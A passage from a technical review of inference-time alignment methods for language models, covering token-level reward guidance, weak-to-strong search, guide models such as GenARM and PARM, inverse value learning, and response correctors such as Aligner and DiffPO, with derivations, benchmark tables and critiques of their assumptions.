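| Chance of the good ending without guidance | Choices guided | No guidance | Best-completion scores | Model 2's own values |
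|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Opening only | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.55 (plain) |
| 30% | Opening and ending | 0.45 | 0.94 | 0.87 (soft) |
| 0.1% | Opening and ending | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.57 (soft) |

Best-completion scores send model 2 to opening A 88% of the time in all three cases. When guidance also covers the ending and the good token is reasonably likely, these scores give a higher reward than model 2's soft values, and the extra drift makes the KL-regularised objective only slightly worse (0.68 compared with 0.70). In the last row, guidance cannot make up for the model's weakness, and the result is worse than with no guidance. A top-ten cut-off could worsen it further, because the good token is so unlikely there that it might never become a candidate.

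Best-completion scores can also fail to distinguish between prefixes. A response can usually recover from a poor start, for instance by correcting a mistake, so many prefixes have equally good best completions. *Rewarding Progress* found the same weakness in very strong provers, which succeed after almost any step. The maximum is also hard to estimate. The training prefixes come from preferred responses, but the maximum is taken over every token in the vocabulary, including many that never appear in that position in the training data. If the network overrates one of these tokens, the loss passes the error back to earlier prefixes.

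FaRMA achieved a higher average reward than the other token-level methods. On summarisation with a 1B Llama model, it averaged 2.05, compared with 1.56 for PARGS, 1.46 for ARGS and 1.15 for controlled decoding. In dialogue with a 2.8B Pythia model, the averages were 1.80 for FaRMA and 1.63 for PARGS, a difference well within the margin of error for 50 prompts. In both cases the reward model started from the same model family as the base model, and no trained scorer was tested with a base model from a different family.

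### Which methods are policy-agnostic

The table applies the three senses of "policy-agnostic" to these methods as their developers used them for token-level guidance.

| Method | Works with a new base model without retraining | Correct score independent of who finishes | Needs only text from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | Yes | Undefined: training does not determine prefix scores | No |
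| PARGS | Yes | No: it depends on the authors of the preference data | No |
| FaRMA | Yes, if the vocabulary is the same | Yes, for the ideal score | No |

FaRMA depends least on the policy but is the least portable, because each of its outputs corresponds to a token in a fixed vocabulary. ARGS and PARGS can convert a candidate back to text and pass it to a reward model with a different vocabulary. All three would need only text from the base model if they used blockwise selection.

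Xie and colleagues provide the best evidence that a scorer can work across model families. They trained one SP-PRM scorer, built on Google's Gemma, and used it with two Llama models without retraining. In the beam search over blocks, 74% of the 3B model's responses were at least as good as the unguided model's when SP-PRM scored them, compared with 68% for a conventional reward model. For the 8B model, the shares were 70% and 66%. The scorer still reflects whoever wrote its preference data.

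## Guidance from the difference between two small models

Fine-tuning a small language model changes its token probabilities, and the size of each change can serve as a score for unfinished text. Several methods apply these changes to a larger, untuned model, so a developer can tune a model with 7 billion parameters and use the result to steer one with 70 billion.

### From a probability ratio to a value function

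Let u be the small model before tuning and t the same model afterwards, and suppose that tuning reached the exact optimum for a reward r at guidance strength λ. The closed-form solution then holds with u as the base model, and taking logarithms gives

log t(y | x) − log u(y | x) = λ · r(x, y) − log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so the log-ratio ranks complete responses exactly as the reward does.

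Both log-probabilities are sums over tokens, so the ratio also splits into one term per token. The token-level form of the optimum gives the term for token z after prefix s:

log t(z | s) − log u(z | s) = λ · (V_soft(s + z) − V_soft(s))

V_soft is the soft value function of u. The right-hand side is λ times the token's advantage in soft value. When we add these terms over a prefix, the intermediate values cancel and leave λ · (V_soft(s) − V_soft(x)). The two small models therefore provide a soft value function without separate training.

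To steer a large base model p, we multiply its probabilities by the ratio:

next-token probability ∝ p(z | s) · (t(z | s) / u(z | s))^α

With α = 1, the guidance is as strong as the original tuning. Researchers call this rule emulated fine-tuning or proxy tuning.

### What the rule assumes about the large model

Multiplying the large model's probability of every complete response by t/u and normalising once would give its exact optimum, because t/u for a complete response depends only on the reward and the prompt. But the rule above normalises at every token, so it uses u's soft values instead of p's. It is exact only if, at each prefix, the soft values of u and p differ by the same amount for every candidate token. It also assumes that tuning reached the optimum and that all three models have the same vocabulary.

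In the two-model example, let model 1 be the small model and model 2 the large one. The rule then gives the same result as guiding model 2 with model 1's soft values, so model 2 chooses opening A 87% of the time instead of the optimal 69%.

Unlike the error of most borrowed value functions, this one can be calculated during generation. With α = 1, the normalising sum at each step is

c(s) = Σ over tokens z of p(z | s) · t(z | s) / u(z | s)

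If p and u are the same model, c(s) is always 1. Otherwise, the product of the c(s) values along a response shows how far the rule has over- or under-produced it. In the example, the product is 0.34 for responses that begin with A and 1 for those that begin with B. A system that sampled many responses and picked one with probability proportional to its product would return a response beginning with A 69% of the time, which is the correct rate. Over a long response the products can vary enormously, so this correction may need very many samples.

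### Searching over chunks

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Search*, apply the ratio to blocks of text, which they call chunks. (They are not the group behind Q♯.) The method is the blockwise beam search from the earlier transfer tests, but it ranks partial responses by

score(s) = log t(s | x) − log u(s | x)

As before, the search needs only samples from the large model. If the small models have a different vocabulary, the system converts each chunk to text and tokenizes it again.

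In the first experiments, a pair of 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models guided models with up to 8 billion parameters. On summarisation, the search beat best-of-16 and emulated fine-tuning and came close to fine-tuning the large models directly. For positive film reviews, emulated fine-tuning did better wherever the vocabularies matched, although it had the advantage of using the best of five guidance strengths. Zhou and colleagues suggest that making a review positive mostly requires changing individual words, which suits token-level guidance.

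They then used an existing pair of 7B models, Zephyr and its version before preference tuning, to guide larger chat models. The table shows results on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's responses to 805 prompts with its own. The win rates are corrected for response length.

| Guided model | No guidance | Emulated fine-tuning | Best-of-N with the log-ratio | Weak-to-strong search |
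|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 10.1% | 9.1% | 13.1% | 13.7% |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 16.2% | 15.5% | 17.6% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9% | – | 25.4% | 27.2% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 34.4% | – | 36.6% | 37.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 16.0% | – | 19.6% | 20.1% |

Zephyr's own win rate is 13.2%, so the four models it improved were already better than it was. This is possible because the ratio cancels whatever the two small models have in common, including most of their gaps in knowledge.

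Best-of-N used the same reward scores and number of samples as the search, but it scored only complete responses, whose rewards don't depend on any model's continuation. It achieved between half and nine tenths of the search's improvement, so most of the benefit in these tests didn't require the small model's values to transfer. Scoring partial responses mattered more with a second 7B pair, Tulu 2. Best-of-16 slightly lowered the win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, while the search raised it by 3.0 points.

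### Different scores for tokens and chunks

Four of the same researchers asked whether the ratio or a trained value function gives better guidance. In *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance* (2024), Liu, Zhou and colleagues call these implicit and explicit values. They trained the explicit value function with the CD-FUDGE loss on existing responses. Their combined method, Integrated Value Guidance (IVG), samples each token from

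p(z | s) · (t(z | s) / u(z | s))^α

and, after every 30 tokens, keeps the two partial responses with the highest explicit value V_θ(s). In the tests below, the Tulu 2 7B pair supplied the ratio. The figures are again length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 Turbo.

| Guided model | No guidance | Ratio on tokens | Ratio on chunks | Explicit values on chunks | IVG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 10.0% | 10.1% | 12.0% | 13.8% | 16.5% |
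| Llama-2-70B-chat | 16.9% | 16.1% | 18.6% | 19.3% | 20.7% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 19.5% | 19.6% | 22.8% | 27.5% | 26.5% |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 25.6% | 25.3% | 28.6% | 32.5% | 33.8% |

Explicit values ranked chunks better than the ratio did for all four models, with both sets of guides. Adding the ratio at the token level to explicit chunk selection helped both Llama models each time, but it lowered the win rate in three of four tests with Mistral and Mixtral.

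The researchers also tried explicit values on individual tokens, which the transfer tests described earlier did not cover. The two Llama models barely changed, but Mistral's average score from a separate reward model fell from 2.05 to −8.01 and Mixtral's from 1.89 to −3.58. The guidance strength, chosen on Llama-2-7B-chat, was evidently far too high for Mistral and Mixtral, but the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of a poor match between the value function and these two models.

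The ratio caused no comparable collapse. Liu and colleagues offer no theory for the difference, but one possible reason is that t and u are both probability distributions. Whatever errors tuning leaves in t, the average of t/u under u is exactly 1 at every prefix. The ratio is therefore consistent for the small model in the sense of Rohatgi and colleagues, so its errors don't compound on that model. If the large model's probabilities resemble the small one's, some of this stability may carry over. A separately trained value network isn't guaranteed to be consistent, even for its own model.

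### A reward model made of token probabilities

GenARM replaces the pair with a single model. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, write the reward as a sum of log-probabilities from a guide g:

r(x, y) = β_r · Σ over tokens of log g(token | preceding text)

They train g on preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. The loss contains no reference model, unlike that of DPO, and they argue that this leaves the guide free to work with different base models. During generation, the system samples from

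p(z | s) · g(z | s)^(1/β)

where a smaller β gives stronger guidance. One pass through each model scores the whole vocabulary.

Xu and colleagues prove that this form can represent any reward, up to a constant for each prompt. Given r, we can set g(y | x) proportional to exp(r(x, y)/β_r), and that distribution is unique. But the proof is about complete responses, and GenARM normalises at every token. To reproduce the optimum token by token, g would have to include the base model's soft values, so each base model would need a different guide.

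Without a reference model, the ideal guide gives equal weight to all endings with the same reward, however unlikely a real model is to write them. Suppose opening A has one ending with reward 1 and one with reward 0, while opening B has a single ending with reward 0.6. At λ = 5, the ideal guide makes model 2 choose A 88% of the time. If B instead has ten endings, each with reward 0.6, this falls to 43%. The optimum is 69% in both cases, because the extra endings don't change the rewards or how often model 2 succeeds after A.

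A trained guide starts as a language model, so its probabilities probably still depend largely on which endings are plausible. If the guide were an untrained copy of the base model and β were 1, GenARM would square the base model's probabilities and rescale them, which is equivalent to sampling at half the temperature. Some of GenARM's improvement could therefore come from making the output less random. Dividing by u would remove this effect, and a test with an untrained guide would show how much of the improvement it accounts for.

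With a 7B guide and a 7B base model, GPT-4 preferred GenARM's responses in 65% of comparisons with ARGS and ARGS's in 26%. In a larger test, a 7B guide steered Tulu 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. At 70B, the guide recovered more than 70% of the gain from training the model itself with DPO, measured by win rates against Tulu 2 7B. Against GPT-4, it recovered about 60% of the gain in length-controlled win rate and 50% in raw win rate.

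GenARM also beat best-of-16 in direct comparisons. Against GPT-4, GenARM had the higher raw win rate, but best-of-16 had the higher length-controlled win rate. Xu and colleagues attribute this to best-of-16's shorter responses, which the length correction favours. *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies the same kind of guide to models that read images as well as text.

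### Guides for several objectives

Users may want different balances between helpfulness and harmlessness. GenARM handles this by training one guide per objective and combining them with weights w₁, w₂ and so on, which add up to one:

p(z | s) · Π over objectives i of g_i(z | s)^(w_i/β)

The guides learn separately, so their scores can conflict, and every additional objective requires another model at generation time. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PARM*, use a single guide that takes the weights as an input:

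p(z | s) · g(z | s, w)^(1/β)

PARM draws new weights for the objectives at each training step and uses them to combine the objectives' losses. A small matrix computed from these weights adjusts the guide's parameters. *UniARM* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) keeps PARM's decoding formula but changes the guide's structure. It computes one set of internal features for all objectives, then rescales and shifts them by amounts that depend on the weights.

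The table compares the methods by hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of possible reward combinations a method's results match or exceed. The figures are comparable only within a row. The last row comes from the PARM experiments and the others from the UniARM experiments.

| Guide and guided model | Objectives | GenARM | PARM | UniARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B guiding Alpaca 7B | 2 | 97.7 | 109.0 | 129.2 |
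| Alpaca 7B guiding Alpaca 65B | 2 | 111.7 | 120.9 | 131.8 |
| Tulu 2 7B guiding Tulu 2 13B | 3 | 97.4 | 119.2 | 125.6 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B guiding Llama-2-7B-chat | 3 | 44.4 | 82.1 | – |

PARM and UniARM condition the guide on the user's preferences, while V0 conditions its forecasts on the model it assesses. A guide could in principle take both inputs. Currently, the guides in PARM and UniARM give the same scores whichever model they steer, so, like GenARM, they depend on how closely the guide matches that model.

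### Training the correction on one model and moving it to others

Inverse value learning is the sharpest test of transfer, because it trains a network specifically to correct one small model and then attaches it to others. Lu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Post-training via Inverse Value Learning*, sample from

p(z | s) · exp(Δ(s, z))

where the network's output Δ is a correction to the base model's logits, its log-probabilities before normalisation. They freeze a small base model and train the network until the combination predicts the next token in a collection of about 86,000 ChatGPT conversations. The network learns from demonstrations rather than preferences, so this is a test of moving instruction-following behaviour, not of maximising a reward.

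The correction depends on the small model's mistakes. If the right token appears 80% of the time in the demonstrations and the small model gives it 10%, the network learns to multiply the token's odds by 36. Applied to a larger model that already gives the token 80%, the same correction would raise the probability to more than 99%.

The researchers trained a 1.1B network on TinyLlama and a 7B network on Llama-2-7B. The table shows scores out of ten on MT-Bench, a conversation test graded by GPT-4. For comparison, the second column gives each model's score after fine-tuning on the same conversations.

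| Base model | Full fine-tuning | 1.1B network | 7B network |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 3.84 | 3.62 | – |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.93 | 4.62 | 5.96 |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.23 | 4.74 | 6.34 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.08 | 4.92 | 6.56 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 5.47 | 3.94 | 5.64 |

The 7B network matched full fine-tuning on the 13B model and on CodeLlama, a version of Llama 2 further trained on code, but fell behind it on the 70B model. With the 1.1B network, replacing the 7B base model with the 70B one added only 0.3 points, compared with 1.15 points under full fine-tuning. The small network therefore limited how much the larger base model improved the output.

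Safety transferred less well than conversational ability. On ToxiGen, a test of how often a model writes toxic text, full fine-tuning reduced the rate to 5% for the 13B model and 0% for the 70B model. With guidance from the 7B network instead, the rates were 57% and 44%. Llama-2-7B itself still had a rate of 50% after fine-tuning, so the network may never have learned the safer behaviour that the larger models acquired from the same data.

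Lu and colleagues describe part of the problem as overfitting to the small base model. When they penalized the size of the corrections, the 70B model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics with the 1.1B network rose from 12.4% to 24.9%, but its ToxiGen rate also rose from 42% to 70%. Training the same network in turn on the 1.1B, 7B and 13B base models improved mathematics less and left toxicity almost unchanged.

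Another version of the network also received the base model's next-token probabilities as input. It did slightly better on the base model it was trained with and worse on a larger one. Information about the base model evidently does not help a network guide other models if it has seen only one during training.

### When two models divide text differently

Emulated fine-tuning, GenARM and inverse value learning all multiply probabilities token by token, so the models must use the same tokens. Different model families use different tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens.

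Suppose the large model has single tokens for "unkind" and "unharmed", while the small models split both words into two tokens, starting with "un". The untuned small model gives "un" a probability of 0.1 and follows it with "kind" or "harmed" equally often. Tuning leaves the probability of "un" unchanged but changes the probabilities of the second token to 10% for "kind" and 90% for "harmed". The correct ratios of tuned to untuned probability for the complete words are therefore 0.2 and 1.8. But when the large model selects its next token, the small models have scored only "un", whose ratio is 1. If we copy that ratio to both words, the guidance has no effect on them. To get the correct ratios, the small models would have to process "un" and score the token that follows, and do the same for every other word they split.

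Lu and colleagues tried to translate between two models' vocabularies. They tokenized the same texts with both tokenizers, matched tokens with similar spelling, and used the match counts to build a matrix that converts one model's logits into the other's vocabulary. In a preliminary check, the converted sequences overlapped with the correct ones by only 42%. When they attached 1.1B networks with the Llama 2 vocabulary to Llama-3-8B, only the one trained on three base models in turn produced acceptable text. It could hold a basic conversation but scored below both full fine-tuning and a network that shared Llama 3's vocabulary.

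More recent work on matching tokens across tokenizers concerns training. In on-policy distillation, a student model learns from the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to the student's responses. *SimpleOPD* (2026) uses only tokens that cover exactly the same characters in both models, because there is no unique way to divide one token's log-probability among several others. *Rethinking Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation* (2026) matches groups of tokens that cover the same text and compares the models' probabilities only over tokens that both vocabularies contain. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) instead divides each log-probability according to how many characters the tokens share, which preserves the total for the response.

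All three methods align text that a model has already written, whereas token-level guidance must score candidates before the model chooses one. Guidance could be restricted to shared tokens, but the models can use the same token differently. In the example, the small models use "un" for both words, while the large model would use it only for words that lack their own token.

Chunk-level methods avoid most of this difficulty because they score finished pieces of text. The Zephyr and Tulu 2 pairs use the Llama 2 tokenizer, yet weak-to-strong search with these pairs raised the win rates of the two Llama 3 models by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

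## Correcting a finished response with a second model

The methods so far steer the base model's own choice of words. A corrector instead reads the prompt and the base model's finished response (the draft) and writes a new one. If p is the base model and C the corrector, the user receives response y with probability

P(y | x) = Σ over drafts d of C(y | d, x) · p(d | x)

A corrector needs only black-box access to the model that wrote the response, so it works with commercial models behind an API. It also receives a complete response, so it does not have to predict how a particular model would finish a partial one.

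No single corrector can produce the optimal policy q for every base model. Suppose a prompt has one good response with reward 1 and one bad response with reward 0. If a base model always writes the good response, so does q, so the corrector must leave good drafts unchanged. If a base model always writes the bad response, q does too, because no λ can raise a probability of zero, so the corrector must also leave bad drafts unchanged. The only corrector that meets both conditions copies every draft, which gives the wrong result for every base model that sometimes writes each response.

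Practical correctors do not aim for q. A corrector that keeps good drafts and fixes 90% of bad ones gives the good response at least 90% of the time with any base model. At λ = 5, q gives it 98% of the time if the base model's rate is 30%, but only 13% if the base model's rate is 0.1%. Correction can therefore improve a weak model far more than reweighting its own responses can. However, the corrector supplies the text that makes the responses better, so it is unclear how much the base model still contributes.

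### Learning from answers and corrections

In *Aligner*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied one corrector to 11 base models. They collected 27,000 questions and had open models from the Alpaca, Vicuna and Llama 2 families answer them. GPT-4, Llama-2-70B-chat and human annotators then revised the answers according to written principles, keeping those that already complied. The team trained three correctors, with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters, on the resulting 50,000 triples of question, answer and correction.

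The loss is −log C(correction | answer, question). Ji and colleagues derive it from the sum over drafts. A single term of that sum can't exceed the whole, so for any draft d

−log P(y | x) ≤ −log C(y | d, x) − log p(d | x)

The last term does not depend on the corrector's parameters, so training the corrector lowers an upper bound on the loss of the combined system. The bound holds for every base model, but it is uninformative for a model that would almost never write d. A corrector may therefore work less well on drafts unlike those it learned from.

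Before this training, the corrector is trained to copy answers unchanged, which improved its final performance. Ji and colleagues also found a direction in the corrector's activations that controls how much it rewrites. Adding more of this direction increased the edit distance between answer and correction almost linearly. The loss has no λ, but the amount added could serve as a rough substitute.

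GPT-4 and human annotators compared each corrected answer with the original. The score is the percentage of comparisons the corrected answer won minus the percentage it lost. The table shows the 7B corrector's score averaged over BeaverTails and HarmfulQA, two sets of mostly harmful questions.

| Base model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | +36.6 | +58.9 |
| Claude 2 | +63.9 | +36.2 |
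| GPT-4 | +17.5 | +26.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | +8.9 | +8.2 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | −0.7 | +3.3 |
| Average of all 11 models | +21.9 | +23.8 |

The paper's abstract gives a much larger average for helpfulness, 68.9%, which comes from tests of empathy and dialogue summarisation. Part of the gain for the commercial models came from adding information to brief refusals, and Claude 2's average answer more than tripled in length after correction. Length can't explain all the results, since corrections shortened the Llama 2 models' answers. On mathematics problems, the 7B corrector improved Llama-2-7B-chat by 12.8% but GPT-4 by only 0.1%, as one would expect if the corrector can fix only mistakes it can recognise.

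Evidence on general instructions conflicts. Ji and colleagues report that their 2B corrector raised GPT-4 Turbo's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 55.0% to 58.3%. When Chen and colleagues ran the released 7B corrector on six base models, it lowered this win rate for all six, for example from 51.6% to 45.1% for Qwen2.5-14B. On MT-Bench, it lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 7.1 to 6.2 on opening questions and from 7.0 to 3.8 on follow-up questions. Ji and colleagues leave multi-turn dialogue to future work, so the corrector may not have been able to handle the follow-up questions. It is also a Llama 2 model, and several of the models whose scores it lowered are newer and stronger.

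None of these experiments compares an old corrector with one retrained for the new base model. An earlier system, Self-Corrector, was tested this way, and according to *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026), applying its trained corrector to a larger model worked about as well as training a new one for that model. This is the most direct evidence that the ability to correct responses carries over between base models.

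Developers can also limit the damage from unnecessary edits. The corrector in *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* (2026) checks for one specified kind of harm and returns an empty string if it finds none, so the draft can be left unchanged. The choice of corrector also matters. Of the three correctors of this type tested in *A Comprehensive Evaluation framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs* (2025), granite-aligner performed best on nearly every benchmark except HarmfulQA.

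### Correcting one sentence at a time

In *Stream Aligner* (Lou, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a corrector model copies or rewrites each sentence the base model proposes, and the base model continues from the corrected text. The corrector learns from revisions written by GPT-4 and two large open models.

This brings back some dependence on the base model. A corrected sentence is useful only if the base model continues well from it, which the training loss doesn't measure. The method also needs an API that can continue a partly written response.

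With Llama-2-70B-chat as the base model, the 2B corrector achieved the paper's headline scores of +41.2 for helpfulness and +36.0 for harmlessness after seven rounds of correction. The scores varied widely with the number of rounds. Helpfulness peaked at +76.1 after three rounds, when harmlessness was only +9.7, and had fallen to +9.9 after ten. Harmlessness was negative at most of the earlier stopping points. Lou and colleagues attribute the fluctuations to unstable evaluation and the later decline in helpfulness to long-winded answers. A developer would have to choose the number of rounds in advance, without knowing which would score best.

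The mathematics results are steadier. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8B corrector raised accuracy by 11.3% and a 2B corrector by 6.1%. For Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an 8B corrector raised accuracy by 3.5%, and a 70B corrector raised it by about the same amount after fifteen rounds. The similar gains from the 8B and 70B correctors suggest that the result does not depend only on the corrector's ability.

In another variant, the corrector writes the rest of the answer itself after a set number of rounds. On mathematics, this variant outperformed the unaided base model after one round, while the variant that returns to the base model each time needed four to six. Both eventually reached similar accuracy. So at least in the early rounds, the corrector's own writing was more useful than the base model's continuations.

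### DiffPO: learning from the best of six responses

DiffPO, a corrector that Chen and colleagues describe as policy-agnostic, is trained on responses from six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Each model responds to every prompt in UltraFeedback, a collection of instructions, and the reward model ArmoRM scores the responses. For each prompt, the highest-scoring response becomes the target, and the other five serve as drafts.

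Aligner's training data pairs each answer with a revision of it, whereas DiffPO's target is a separate response that another model wrote without seeing the draft. DiffPO's corrector is therefore trained on few examples that keep the good parts of a draft and repair the rest. It learns to move from any of the five drafts to the same target, which Gemma-2-9B-it, the strongest of the six models, probably often wrote.

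Training combines two losses. The consistency loss is

L_con = Σ over positions i of KL( C(· | x, first i − 1 tokens of the target) ‖ C(· | x, first i − 1 tokens of the draft) )

The first distribution serves as a fixed teacher. At position 20, for example, the corrector reads the first 19 tokens of the draft and learns to make the prediction it would have made after the first 19 tokens of the target. The autoregressive loss is ordinary fine-tuning on the target:

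L_AR = −Σ over positions i of log C(token i of the target | x, earlier tokens of the target)

This keeps the corrector able to write fluent text. The total loss is L_AR + 1000 · L_con, and all responses are padded or cut to 256 tokens.

At inference, DiffPO starts from the draft and updates every position at the same time:

new token i = the most probable token under C after the prompt and the current tokens before i

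Repeated passes turn the draft into the final response. Chen and colleagues compare this process to diffusion, which turns random noise into an image or text over many steps, and the method takes its name from this analogy. But the corrector is an ordinary language model that processes text from left to right.

### Gaps in the derivation

Chen and colleagues present DiffPO as a way of optimising the standard KL-regularised objective. They start from the formula behind DPO, which expresses the probability that people prefer response w to response l in terms of the optimal policy π*:

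σ( β log [π*(w | x) / p(w | x)] − β log [π*(l | x) / p(l | x)] ), where β = 1/λ

They then substitute π*(y | x) = C(y | d, x) · p(d | x), with l as the draft d. The factor p(d | x) cancels, which leaves

σ( β log [C(w | l, x) / C(l | l, x)] − β log [p(w | x) / p(l | x)] )

The consistency loss is supposed to handle the first term. Chen and colleagues treat the second as a constant and conclude that the corrector can learn independently of the base model.

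The substitution leaves out the sum over drafts. The product C(y | d, x) · p(d | x) is the probability of one particular draft followed by one particular correction, but many drafts can lead to the same response. Suppose the base model writes w and l equally often, and the corrector always keeps w and replaces l with w 90% of the time. Users then receive w 95% of the time, 19 times as often as l, but the substitution gives a ratio of 9. Ji and colleagues avoid this error by keeping the sum and bounding it.

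The second term is constant with respect to the corrector's parameters, but it varies with the pair of responses and with the base model. Because it sits inside σ, it changes how strongly each pair should influence training. With β = 1 and a reward gap of 2, if the base model assigns w and l equal probability, the formula is satisfied when the corrector replaces l with w 7.4 times as often as it keeps l. If the base model assigns w a tenth of the probability of l, the ratio falls to 0.74, so the corrector should keep l more often than it replaces it with w. The formula therefore implies a different corrector for each base model, which contradicts the conclusion Chen and colleagues draw from it.

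The two losses don't implement the formula, because they contain neither β nor the sizes of the reward gaps. ArmoRM's scores only determine which response becomes the target. DiffPO is easier to understand as imitation of the best of six responses. That could still work well. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a more rigorous theoretical analysis.

### How much the draft matters

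Chen and colleagues trained three versions of DiffPO, starting the 2B and 9B versions from Google's Gemma 2 models and the 8B version from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table shows length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, with responses limited to 256 tokens.

| Base model | Alone | With DiffPO-2B | With DiffPO-8B | With DiffPO-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 15.6 | 39.4 | – | 50.7 |
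| Mistral-7B-SFT | 20.2 | – | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-SFT | 22.1 | – | 36.2 | 49.7 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 32.8 | – | 35.9 | 56.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 33.4 | 39.9 | – | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 35.5 | 42.6 | – | 55.7 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 36.8 | – | 36.4 | 55.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 45.0 | 43.9 | – | 57.9 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 46.1 | – | – | 58.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 51.6 | 43.7 | – | 55.1 |
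| GPT-4o | 53.6 | – | – | 58.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 54.9 | – | – | 55.1 |

Each corrector brings very different base models to similar scores. Responses corrected by DiffPO-8B score between 34 and 36 whichever model wrote them, and the score of its own backbone, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, is essentially unchanged. With DiffPO-2B, corrected responses score between 39 and 44, so correction helps the weak models but lowers Qwen2.5-14B's score by almost eight points. With DiffPO-9B, a line fitted to the twelve results has a slope of 0.2, so a base model that scores ten points higher on its own scores only about two points higher after correction.

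The decoding rule may explain this. Each token depends only on the prompt and the tokens before it, so the first token is final after one pass, the second after two, and so on. If decoding continues until nothing changes, the result is exactly what the corrector would write by itself when it always picks the most probable token, and the draft affects only the number of passes. Stopping earlier preserves some of the draft's influence, and the variation in DiffPO-9B's scores suggests that some remained.

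Training may also have changed the correctors very little. The appendix gives a learning rate of 10⁻⁹, which would barely change the weights in one pass through the data. This may be a misprint, but if it is correct, DiffPO-9B is nearly the same model as Gemma-2-9B-it.

Having the backbone answer the prompts alone would separate the corrector's contribution from the draft's. Chen and colleagues report this control for the 8B version. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scores 36.8 alone, 36.4 after fine-tuning with the autoregressive loss, and 36.4 when DiffPO-8B corrects its drafts, so the corrector did not improve on its backbone on this benchmark. They do not report the control for the 9B version, which produced the paper's strongest results.

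*AlphaDPO* (2024) gives a rough idea of how Gemma-2-9B-it would perform alone in the DiffPO experiments. It reports a length-controlled win rate of 48.7% for the model, but the figures are not directly comparable, because Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct score 13 to 14 points lower there than in the DiffPO experiments. If Gemma's score differed by the same amount, it would rise to about 62%, above every result in the table. Even without that adjustment, 48.7% is close to what DiffPO-9B achieves with the weakest drafts.

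A second control would be Gemma-2-9B-it fine-tuned on similar data, again answering alone. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (Sun, 2026) reports 66.9% to 78.2% for such models trained with several methods. That experiment also used a different set-up, but it shows that a developer who can run a 9B corrector should first test whether a tuned 9B model does as well without the draft.

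### The case for weak-to-strong correction

Chen and colleagues interpret the same table as evidence of weak-to-strong improvement, in which a small model improves a much larger one. Their interpretation has some support, since DiffPO-9B raised the score of every base model they tested, including GPT-4o and a 70-billion-parameter model. Better drafts also usually led to better results, which would not happen if the corrector ignored the drafts.

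On MT-Bench's opening questions, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 7.4 alone and 8.2 with DiffPO-9B. No other base model exceeded 7.8 with the same corrector, so the 70B model's drafts seem to have contributed to the higher score. However, its score on follow-up questions fell from 7.6 to 7.3 with the corrector, and the benchmark has only 80 questions. DiffPO-8B scored 6.9 to 7.0 overall with four base models, slightly above the 6.8 its backbone scored alone. Chen and colleagues also report gains in helpfulness and harmlessness on HH-RLHF, but ArmoRM both chose the training targets and graded those responses.

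The 9B corrector was almost as strong at conversational writing as the 70B model it corrected, so size is a poor measure of weakness here. *Gemma 2* (2024) reports blind comparisons by human raters in which Gemma-2-9B had an Elo rating of 1187 and Llama-3-70B had 1206. With a gap of 19 points, people would choose the 70B model about 53% of the time.

*What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026) studies refinement, the more general practice of having a model revise a text, and includes the control missing from the DiffPO experiments. It tested a strong and a weak model on literary translation. When the weak model revised the strong model's translations, quality fell but stayed well above that of the weak model's own translations. When the strong model revised the weak model's translations, quality rose sharply, though not to the level the strong model reached by revising its own. The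 draft affected the result in these experiments, but the reviser largely determined the attainable quality. If the same holds for DiffPO, a corrector that raises a base model's score is probably better than the base model at that task.

Two other studies found that revision needs a capable model. *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* (2026) varied the sizes of the models that wrote, criticised and revised an answer, and the size of the reviser mattered most. When a 32B model filled the other roles, revision made the answers worse in 12 of 30 combinations of reviser and benchmark. The smallest reviser often changed parts that were already correct. In *Efficient Real-time Refinement of Language Model Text Generation* (2025), small models could check statements as the text was generated, but a 7B model that also rewrote them either did not improve the text or made it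 worse.

Correction can also help without a stronger second model. *Speculative Correction* (2026) uses an actual diffusion language model, which can revise tokens anywhere in a draft. When the same model wrote and revised the drafts, accuracy on HumanEval, a programming test, rose from 41.5% to 62.2%. Unlike DiffPO-9B's gains, this one can't come from adding a better model.

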